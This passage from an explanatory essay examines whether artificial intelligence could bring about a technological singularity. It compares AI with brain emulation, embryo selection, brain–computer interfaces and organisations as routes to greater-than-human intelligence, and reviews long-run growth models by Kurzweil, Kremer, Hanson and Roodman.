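# Artificial intelligence as a route to a technological singularity, and intelligence as a cause of cosmic-scale change

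## What a singularity would be, and three claims to keep apart

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that it transforms human affairs beyond prediction or control. Many of the writers who expect one think that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. In their view, once machines do research better than people do, machines will design the next machines, and human ability will no longer limit the pace of progress. Some add that intelligence far above the human level could eventually rearrange matter and energy on the scale of stars and galaxies. Critics answer that nobody has seen either happen, and that both forecasts extend trends and analogies well beyond the evidence.

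In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a usable value, often because the value becomes infinite. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quotes this passage in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) and counts nine meanings of the term in the later literature. One places the singularity at the point where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the reverse of what most people have in mind.

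The confusion matters more now that people use the word "singularity" to describe the present. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes one of the people building AI as saying "We are in the Singularity", and reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential". Whether we are in the Singularity depends on which kind the speaker meant.

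### Three senses of the word

The oldest of the three main senses is a feedback process. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because that work includes designing machines, it could design better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition people often leave out when quoting him. Good expected the machine to run on vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a good guess today. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build it in the twentieth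 century, which did not happen.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, emphasized a limit to prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) said that once minds greater than ours drive events, people will have to discard their models of the future. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. He did not consider fast progress alone a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he thought, ever better gadgets would produce only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* kept the same criterion,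 "creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans".

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects this because he believes technology grows exponentially, though people assume it grows linearly because they judge by their recent past. In Kurzweil's singularity, people merge with their machines, whereas Good pictured machines that leave people behind.

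These senses overlap, and many authors use more than one. Vinge, for instance, expected both Good's runaway and the wall. But the senses can also be separated, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, showed in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. He sorted singularity talk into three schools, Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

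The three core claims are broadly compatible. The first is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The second is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the result will differ in kind from anything before it. The third is that minds smarter than ours could use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still.

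The three claims conflict in their strong versions. Strong Accelerating Change is the claim that progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. The strong Event Horizon is the claim that the future after smarter-than-human AI arrives is absolutely unpredictable, because we would have to be as smart as the AI to predict what it would do, just as we would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. The strong Intelligence Explosion is the claim that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until progress runs at the speed of transistors. A forecast that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts the Event Horizon because it predicts what nobody could predict.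 It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion because it keeps progress on its old schedule after much faster minds have taken over the research.

Yudkowsky lists himself among the advocates of the intelligence explosion, so he was not neutral, but the logic holds regardless. The strong form of the prediction limit is probably the weakest of the three claims. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat a beginner. Similarly, we might know little about how a superhuman mind would act and still be able to say something about what it could achieve.

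A singularity in Vinge's sense does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises at a constant pace from a very low start. For a long time, people notice little. Then the machines pass through and beyond the fairly narrow range of human abilities, which looks to observers like a sudden jump.

### Three kinds of growth

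Much of the argument depends on how fast something grows. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, though the word is often used loosely to mean "very fast". Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and at first grow by 0.1 a year. The linear one keeps adding 0.1 every year. The exponential one keeps growing at 10 per cent a year. The hyperbolic one grows at a percentage rate that rises with its size: 10 per cent a year when it is at 1, 20 per cent at 2, and 100 per cent at 10.

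| Years from the start | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | no finite value |
| 20 | 3.0 | 7.4 | formula no longer applies |

The hyperbolic column takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. Infinitely many such doublings fit into ten years, which is why the formula breaks down at a definite date. Exponential growth has no such date. It gets very large, but every doubling takes as long as the last. (All three columns come from one equation that Sandberg reviews, in which the rate of growth is a constant times the quantity raised to some power. The power is 0 for the linear column, 1 for the exponential and 2 for the hyperbolic.)

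Hardly anyone believes that a real quantity will become infinite. Kurzweil says growth rates "will still be finite", but so steep that the change will seem to rupture history. Sandberg found few if any defenders of literally infinite progress, and he complains that people dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because the word "singularity" suggests it. A formula that reaches infinity at a finite date can still describe the years before that date quite well. The infinity is most sensibly read as a point where some factor outside the model takes over and the process changes in kind.

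### Intelligence and its superlatives

The literature needs a definition of intelligence that applies to machines. IQ is unsuitable because it scores a person relative to a population. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out that some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the population of machines changes as technology advances, so an absolute scale makes more sense. Their own definition, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, is, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They expected some of their colleagues to object to it, but *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks it among the definitions closest to a consensus.

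That definition does not require consciousness, a human style of thought or good judgement about which goals are worth having. It ties intelligence to results across many environments, but it does not imply that a more intelligent agent can do anything. What an agent can achieve also depends on what its particular environment allows, so even a brilliant castaway on a bare rock cannot build a boat without timber.

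Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Some authors include more in the definition. One entry in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) has AGI improving "its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning", so anyone who uses that definition and claims to have built AGI is also claiming that it improves itself. The first definition is better because it leaves open whether AGI would do so.

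A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains of interest. Vinge doubted that speed alone would bring a mind close to this. He called a human-level mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of thought.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the singularity as the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. They also adopt a distinction between two forms of recursive self-improvement. In the weak form, a system gets better at its tasks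 within a fixed method, and the gains shrink. In the strong form, it gets better at improving itself, and the gains might compound. Axios reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for AI that can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. An AI system that writes useful code for its successor meets the first definition in this paragraph but may well fail to meet either the strong form or Axios's definition.

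### Three claims

With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate three claims that often travel together:

1. AI would bring about a singularity.
2. AI is the likeliest route to a singularity.
3. Intelligence could in time reshape matter on a cosmic scale, that is, deliberately rearrange matter and energy on the scale of a star, a galaxy or more.

The first claim is that sufficiently capable AI would lead to a singularity. Because "singularity" has three senses, someone could accept this claim for Vinge's wall and reject it for Good's explosion. The second claim compares AI with other possible routes, including brain–computer interfaces, biological enhancement of people, and whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain's structure and activity on a computer. The third claim, about cosmic reach, is not specifically about AI or speed. Kurzweil combines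 the three claims into one story, in which the singularity begins on Earth and intelligence spreads into the universe in a later epoch. But none of the claims entails another, as four invented cases show.

AI could be capable of bringing about a singularity without being the likeliest route to one. Suppose AI able to do original research would set off an intelligence explosion, but is so hard to build that nobody will manage it for two centuries. Meanwhile, surgeons learn to enhance human brains, and the enhanced people set off an explosion within fifty years. Vinge came close to holding such a view. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was "a much easier road" to superhuman minds than pure AI.

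Now suppose that every route fails. AI stalls at the level of a competent engineer, for example, and brain implants improve little besides memory. Suppose also that a well-informed forecaster had given AI a 3 per cent chance of leading to a singularity and each other route less than 1 per cent. The forecaster still ranked the routes correctly, because AI was the most likely route even though it did not lead to a singularity.

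Both claims about AI could be true while the claim about cosmic reach is false. In such a world, everybody rightly thinks AI is the most likely cause of an intelligence explosion, AI does cause one, and life on Earth becomes unrecognisable within a decade. But nothing the machines build survives the journey between stars, and whatever they place around the Sun in large numbers breaks up in collisions, and no amount of intelligence can solve either problem.

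Finally, intelligence could reshape matter on a cosmic scale even if both claims about AI were false. Suppose a civilisation never has a singularity. Its AI levels off as a useful tool, and its slim chance of a runaway lay in biological enhancement, which also failed to produce one. Its industry grows by 1 per cent a year, using methods that each generation understands and can plan around. After three thousand years, its output is about nine trillion times larger, and it is taking apart planets to enclose its star.

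Evidence for one of the three claims does not automatically support the others. A measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research is relevant to whether AI would bring about a singularity, but has almost no bearing on whether machines can cross interstellar space. A calculation about the energy of stars, in turn, has almost no bearing on whether AI would bring about a singularity.

### Permitted, probable, observed

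Each of the three claims also has stronger and weaker versions, and much of the dispute arises because proponents defend a weaker version than the one critics attack.

The weakest claim is only that known physics permits a singularity. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. For a system of one kilogram and one metre, the limit is about 10<sup>43</sup> bits. The bound rules out infinite memory, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will ever build a memory anywhere near the limit.

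Calling something probable is a stronger claim than calling it possible, and it risks being wrong, as Good was about the twentieth century. The period Vinge forecast still has a few years left. More recently, Jack Clark (2026) estimated in *Import AI 455* that there is at least a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he sees the work up close but also has a stake in it. His forecast covers only the mechanism, not whether each successor would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going.

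Observation is the most demanding standard, and little has been observed so far. Axios reports that frontier models are beginning to automate research, while people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form of self-improvement. That is only weak evidence against a future singularity, since anything that happens for the first time lacks a precedent, but it means the case for one has to rest on what people can examine now, such as how much AI contributes to AI research and whether each further advance takes more effort than the one before.

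## Five routes to greater-than-human intelligence compared

In 1993 Vinge listed four ways in which people might produce an intelligence greater than their own. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks could do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers could become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists could also improve the human brain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five routes, and his main addition was whole brain emulation. The other four were AI, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

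Bostrom and Vinge both took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that one of them would work, but they favored different routes. Bostrom thought AI was the most likely to succeed, whereas Vinge thought it would be much easier to build on the intelligence people already have.

### Building a mind or copying one

On the AI route, developers don't need to understand how a human brain works. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation (2014) that programmers could borrow a few principles from the brain, work out a design mathematically, or use brute computing power to search for one, as genetic algorithms do by imitating natural selection. Today's leading systems combine neural networks, which are loosely based on biology, with enormous computing power. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general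 enough to count as AGI. They wrote the paper at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, so they know the systems well but also have a stake in how people see them.

Whole brain emulation copies a mind that already works. In the procedure Bostrom describes, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices through an array of microscopes. Software recognises the neurons in the images and traces the connections between them. Researchers then combine this three-dimensional map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a very large computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

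The maps have improved much since he wrote that. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an entire adult fruit-fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

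A map also contains much less than an emulation needs. It records which neurons connect, but little about how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. In a simplified simulation based on the fly's wiring, researchers applied the same basic rule to every neuron and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. This gives some support to the view that wiring carries most of the information. But nobody has shown that such a model learns or remembers as a particular fly did, and a copy of a person would need to learn and remember as that person did.

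Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that slicing dead tissue will ever be enough for emulation. He argues that much of the brain's information processing takes place inside cells and synapses, so researchers would need to observe those processes in living tissue on a large scale. This would probably require nanometre-scale probes, which don't exist in anything like the required form. If he is right, emulation needs at least one more invention besides faster microscopes and bigger computers.

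### Enhancing the brain by choosing embryos

Embryo selection is the best-studied proposal for biological enhancement. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often produce several embryos. A clinic can read the DNA of each and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

How much this could raise intelligence is a fairly simple calculation. Siblings differ in only about half of the genetic variation found in the population. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and if a score captures a share *v* of the variation in IQ, the scores of embryos from one couple have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*v*/2) points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So the expected gain from picking the best of ten embryos,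 compared with picking one at random, is

gain ≈ 1.54 × 15 × √(*v*/2).

Almost all of the disagreement is about *v*. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos, equivalent to a score that captures half the variation, and got a gain of 11.5 points. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used data from 2016 and 2017 to estimate that common variants explain about a third of the variation, which gives an upper bound of 9 points on the gain. A more sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, bases its estimate on comparisons between siblings, which remove much of the influence of family background that would otherwise be counted as genetic.

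| Share of IQ variation captured | Where the figure comes from | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 11.5 points |
| 33% | Gwern's upper bound | about 9 points |
| 14% | upper limit from sibling comparisons | about 6 points |
| 4.9% | a score available in 2022 | about 3.6 points |

(The last gain is calculated from that score using the formula.) Some geneticists now report scores that correlate at about 0.5 with general ability after correction for measurement error, which would mean a gain of seven or eight points. Even that is about the same as the typical difference between one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart, which is 8 points according to *Science fictions*.

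Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. By the same formula, doubling the gain from ten embryos takes around a thousand, and even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for one couple. The evidence for other mental traits is no stronger. The historian Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, notes that the latest score for years of schooling explains about 15 per cent of the variation among unrelated white Americans and only about 5 per cent among siblings. According to an opinion article in Live Science (2026), there is still no agreed standard for how accurate such predictions must be before clinics may use them.

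The harder limit is time. A child conceived in 2026 using embryo selection will not finish a doctorate until the 2050s. If each generation took 25 years and gained 6 points, a family line would need 250 years to gain 60 points, assuming useful variation did not run out first. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection on its own may have significant, though probably not drastic, effects over the next fifty years.

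Iterated embryo selection would avoid the wait of a human generation between rounds of selection. Technicians would derive eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a selected embryo, combine them into new embryos, select again, and repeat, completing several generations in the laboratory within a few years. According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations, and the main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Even if that obstacle were removed, the final embryo would have to grow up before anyone could know whether the genetic score used for selection, which was fitted to ordinary people, still predicts anything for a genome unlike any that has existed, or what else the selection had changed.

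### Connecting brains to machines and to one another

Brain–computer interfaces read signals from the brain through electrodes, or send signals into it. In 1993 Vinge guessed that a link of 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. Existing interfaces are still well below 100 bits per second. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. About one word in four was wrong when she could use a large vocabulary. If an English word carries about ten bits, the implant's rate was around ten bits per second.

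This was a remarkable gain for the woman who used it, but the interface has yet to match ordinary speech, so it is still far from providing superhuman intelligence. It is also unclear whether more bandwidth would help much. The eyes already deliver far more information than people can think about, so understanding is usually the bottleneck for a healthy person. Vinge saw this difficulty and wrote that placing a grid of fast receivers in an adult brain "certainly won't do it". He suggested having the grid present while the brain develops, starting with animal embryos. In humans, that approach would be as slow as embryo selection.

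A commenter on the LessWrong post *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* thinks brain-computer interfaces could still plausibly come first. The commenter argues that volunteers would be easy to find and that treatments for blindness or mental illness would gradually lead to enhancement. That is a reasonable answer to legal and social objections, but the scientific problem remains, because nobody knows what to connect to a healthy brain to make it reason better.

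Unlike the other routes, organisations already provide examples of superhuman intelligence. A company can design and build an airliner, which no single person could do. Research institutes long ago met the standard of outperforming any individual, so Genewein and colleagues set a higher one for superintelligence. They require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology.

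Some evidence suggests that groups, like individuals, vary in general ability. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a range of tasks and found that groups that did well at one tended to do well at others. The members' average intelligence predicted a group's general ability only weakly. Their skill at reading one another's feelings and how evenly they took turns speaking predicted it better. Other psychologists have since disputed how robust the effect is. If the effect holds, people could get more out of the same minds by organising them well, but it does not suggest that a well-run group can keep improving itself without limit.

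Vinge thought the internet was progressing fastest of all the ways to amplify intelligence, and that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". Billions of people have since come online, and research has surely gone faster as a result, but the runaway growth in intelligence he had in mind has not followed. The internet's largest contribution to superhuman intelligence so far may well be the text that AI systems learned from.

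### The five routes on the same tests

A route might produce a mind slightly better than ours and go no further. Runaway growth in intelligence depends as much on what follows the first success as on the success itself, so we can usefully compare routes by how quickly people or machines could improve the product, spread it and use it to make another.

| Route | One improvement cycle | Copying the product | Room for more hardware | Trials on people | Does the product help make the next one? |
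|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Months to a year or two | Exact and cheap | Large | Few | Yes, directly |
| Whole brain emulation | Unknown before the first success, then perhaps months | Exact and cheap | Large | Some, to scan and check | Yes, as a researcher |
| Biological enhancement | About 25 years | Genes only, without knowledge or skill | Almost none | Essential | Yes, after it grows up |
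| Brain–computer interfaces | Several years | The device only | Outside the skull | Essential | Slightly, so far |
| Networks and organisations | Years | Methods spread, people do not | Better tools and more people | None | Yes, slowly |

The entries are rough, but AI does best or joint best on every test except trials on people, which organisations can do without. AI also attracts most of the money and talent. Genewein and colleagues report that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade, while each dollar has bought steadily more computing. Nobody is spending on that scale to emulate brains or to make organisations wiser.

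*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) groups the advantages of digital minds into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and freedom from human handicaps. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave a similar list that year. It included editability, since a programmer can change a digital mind's code far more easily than a surgeon can rewire a brain.

Genewein and colleagues update these lists with six advantages that grow as computers improve. AI systems can take in and produce information very quickly, and today's models can read several books in seconds. They can also think faster, either by speeding up each step or by doing more steps in parallel. Their working memory can be far larger than a person's. They can move to a different computer, perhaps even while running. They can copy themselves exactly, including everything they have learned. Finally,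 identical neural networks can share experience by averaging the adjustments each made while learning, whereas each person who learns to fly an aircraft has to start from the beginning.

An emulated brain would have some of these advantages, since its owners could copy it, pause it and run it faster. Pooling what two emulations had learned would be much harder, because no two brains have the same wiring, and copies of one brain would diverge as they learned. Eth thinks an emulation's design would also be harder to improve, because evolution left the brain messy and its architecture limits what can be done with it. He expects a takeoff from emulation to be much slower than one from AI built from scratch.

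Digital minds also have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation, which brains use, could in principle take less energy. They also report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people think in useful abstractions partly because they communicate so slowly. A mind that can convey only a few words a second must form compact models of the world, which machines with fast connections may never have to do. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems at least some of our abstractions, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

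The tests in the table measure how fast a route would progress once it worked, but they are much less useful for judging whether it will work. That matters a great deal, because an AI system that can be copied perfectly but never has an important original idea would only give us more of what we already had. Biological enhancement scores badly on speed, but it starts from brains that have already produced original science. Anyone who thinks AI will stall before it can do the same has a good reason to rank the routes differently.

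### The case for another route

Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence should be easier than working out what humans are and then building machines that are all of that, because the "hardest development problems have already been solved" in humans. He thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge's argument was sensible in 1993, when AI programs could do little outside narrow tasks. But it assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, which he thought would hold AI back. Training has largely removed that requirement, because developers can produce a capable network without being able to explain how it works.

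He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to see whether together they could be better than either alone. Organisers took this up, and for some years strong players with computers beat computers alone. Chess programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little, if anything. The example shows that amplification can be a stage on the way to AI, with the human share shrinking as the machine improves, though human judgement may remain useful for much longer in research than in chess, which is a closed game with fixed rules. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as the end of this process, when a system alone performs virtually as well as it does with a large group of people, but they decided that this bar was too high for their purposes.

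The economist Robin Hanson makes the case for emulation in *The Age of Em*. In Eth's summary, the scenario begins when hiring an emulated worker costs less than hiring a human for the same job. Employers then copy the most productive emulations in great numbers, and the copies take over almost all work. Hanson estimated that they might typically think about 1,000 times faster than we do, which would give an emulated researcher a thousand years of thought in one calendar year. Vinge's point that a fast dog is still a dog applies less here, because the minds would be copies of very able people. They would still have to wait for any experiment that takes a year.

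This scenario is attractive because people could copy the brain without discovering how intelligence works. But as Eth points out, Hanson assumes that emulation arrives long before AI built from scratch otherwise would. Costs need time to fall and an economy of emulations needs time to settle down, even though the emulations could be working on AI throughout. That order of events looks much less likely in 2026 than it did when Hanson wrote, because brain mapping is at the scale of a fly and AI systems already write software.

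Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge, so he does not treat them as separate routes. Technology would extend the brain until most of a person's thinking took place outside the biological part. There would then be no moment when machines surpassed humanity. But the biological part would hardly improve, and nearly all the growth in intelligence would come from the attached machinery. Whether we call the result an enhanced human or an AI with a human component matters a great deal for what becomes of us, but either way the pace of change would depend mainly on progress in AI.

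Mixed routes of this kind may be the most realistic. AI has already helped with brain mapping. For the fruit-fly map, it traced neurons through the microscope images, and people corrected its mistakes. Eth describes a longer chain in which better AI helps to design chips, better chips speed up neuroscience and nanotechnology, and those advances make brain probes possible. So AI that fell well short of starting a singularity could still make emulation feasible.

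Progress on the other routes would also help AI. Bostrom expected genetically enhanced people to make faster progress in computer science and so bring forward the day when machines overtake us, though he did not expect them to keep up with machines. He also thought that attempts at emulation would probably teach engineers enough about the brain to build AI loosely modelled on it before any faithful copy worked. Eth would prefer emulation to come first because he thinks it safer, but even he expects AI designed from scratch to follow and surpass it.

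"The most likely route" could therefore mean either the technology that first produces greater-than-human intelligence or the one in which a runaway would take place. Someone could reasonably argue for enhanced people or emulations in the first sense, but AI has a stronger claim in the second, since several of the other routes lead to it.

### Does having five routes make a singularity more likely?

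Vinge and Bostrom both argued that the existence of several possible routes should make us more confident that a singularity will happen, because it fails to happen only if every route fails. They are right that an extra route cannot lower the chance that at least one succeeds, provided it doesn't draw resources from the others, but that doesn't settle how much it raises the chance.

Suppose, with numbers made up for the example, that AI has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a singularity this century. Emulation and biological enhancement have 2 per cent each, and interfaces and organisations 1 per cent each. Suppose also that the five chances are independent, so that the failure of one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all five fail is then

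0.80 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.753,

and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 25 per cent. AI contributes 20 of the 26 percentage points that the individual chances add up to, or about three quarters. It is clearly the likeliest route. Yet the odds are about three to one that no singularity happens at all, and the other four routes together raise the chance by less than five points.

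Assuming that the routes are independent is generous, because they share many possible causes of failure. Vinge said that three of his four routes depended largely on better computer hardware, and that if chip design became too complex to automate, hardware improvement would level off and there would be no runaway. He also reported a minority view among researchers that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, which would have left the computers of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. That would rule out emulation for a long time and might also slow AI, though AI need not copy neurons to work. A catastrophe that destroys us first, which Bostrom names as an exception, would close every route.

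Diminishing returns to research may be the most important shared cause. If each advance in understanding intelligence takes much more effort than the last, this would slow machines that design machines, enhanced people, emulated scientists and better-run institutes equally, because they would all be working on the same increasingly difficult problems.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that such an obstacle blocks all five routes. If it doesn't, each route's chance of success is double that in the first example, or 40 per cent for AI, 4 per cent for emulation, and so on. Each route's overall chance is unchanged, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 24.7 to 23.4 per cent. The drop is small because the minor routes added so little to the total.

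The result is very different if the routes are equally promising. If each of the five has a 20 per cent chance of success and they are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. The same shared obstacle lowers this to 46 per cent. If all five must succeed or fail together, the probability is 20 per cent, the same as for a single route.

So the argument from several routes needs at least two routes that have a substantial chance of success and would mostly fail for different reasons. The state of brain mapping, embryo selection and interfaces gives little reason to think these routes have a substantial chance, at least for the next few decades. Biological enhancement is the most independent route, since it could continue even if chips stopped improving. But it is also the slowest of the five, so if AI failed, biological enhancement would take generations to produce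 greater-than-human intelligence.

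## The argument from long-run growth curves

Some writers believe we can forecast a singularity without knowing which technology will cause it. Population, output and technology have grown much faster in recent centuries than in the thousands of years before, and the acceleration looks fairly regular. They argue that if it continues, growth will become fast enough to transform everything within a lifetime or so. On this view, AI is just the most likely reason for the acceleration to continue.

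### Milestones, people and output

Kurzweil's version is the best known. His law of accelerating returns is the claim that each stage of evolution or technology produces better tools for making the next stage, so progress keeps speeding up. In a 2001 essay on it, he estimated that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

Kurzweil's main historical evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows how long it took for the next one to follow. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between events shrinks steadily towards the present. To show that he hadn't picked events to suit himself, Kurzweil repeated the exercise with lists from fifteen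 sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a separate projection of how much computing power people will be able to afford.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used population, which is easier to define, and gave a reason why its growth should accelerate. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and a larger population contains more potential inventors, so technology improves faster. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which increased the population rather than income per person. Together these steps imply that the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth.

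Kremer tested this on population estimates running from 125,000 people a million years ago to 5.3 billion in 1990. Population grew by about 0.04 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, by 0.07 per cent from then until 1600, and by 2 per cent in the 1960s. In his simplest regression, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth. That share fell to 62 per cent when he gave more weight to the long early periods, but the relationship remained clear.

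Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. By 1500 their technology ranked in the same order as their land area, which he takes as a guide to their starting populations. Flinders Island had no inhabitants left. If every ranking of the five places were equally likely, this one would have a 1 in 120 chance. But larger places also tend to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not explain the whole pattern.

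Robin Hanson doubts that growth accelerated smoothly. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits 54 estimates of world output over two million years with a few periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth. In the May 2000 revision, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial economy was approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern repeats, another transition could come within a century, and output would then double every one to three weeks.

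That figure depends heavily on how Hanson joined the modes. When he simply added exponentials, which fitted the data almost as well, the estimated next doubling time ranged from about 18 days to four years. With only two completed transitions since hunting began, there is very little evidence that the size of the jumps follows any rule.

The most careful statistical attempt is David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Roodman worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder with a long-standing interest in AI risk. He modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, since 10,000 BC. His model includes random shocks to growth, such as epidemics, so it gives a probability for each possible future instead of a single curve. Its key parameter is the scale effect, which describes how the growth rate changes with the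 size of the economy. He estimated it at 0.55, which means that an economy ten times as large tends to grow about three and a half times as fast.

The model projects that world output will become infinite, with a median year of 2047. Other choices of data gave 2041 and 2060. Roodman calls the result implausible on its face and doesn't believe output can become infinite. He reads the projection as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He thinks it could collapse or grow enormously, and that AI is the most plausible cause of such growth.

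He also reports the model's failures. Since 1960 world output has grown more slowly than the model predicts, falling further behind with each decade. When he fitted the same model to income per head in France, his stand-in for the most advanced economies, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BC. The early data are also less independent of Kremer's than they look. Nobody knows what people earned in 10,000 BC, so Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year, and for most of the period his output series grows mainly because population does.

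A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's essay for general readers, objected that anyone who assumes that growth rises with the size of the economy will mathematically get an explosion. This is partly right. Roodman estimated this scale effect from the data, and the estimate could have been zero, which would have meant ordinary exponential growth. But he did assume that the same scale effect holds over the past 12,000 years and into the future, and the explosion depends on that assumption. The assumption is also why the model gives an absurdly small chance, about one in 10<sup>69</sup>, that output starting from its 2019 level never reaches infinity.

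### The forecast for 13 November 2026

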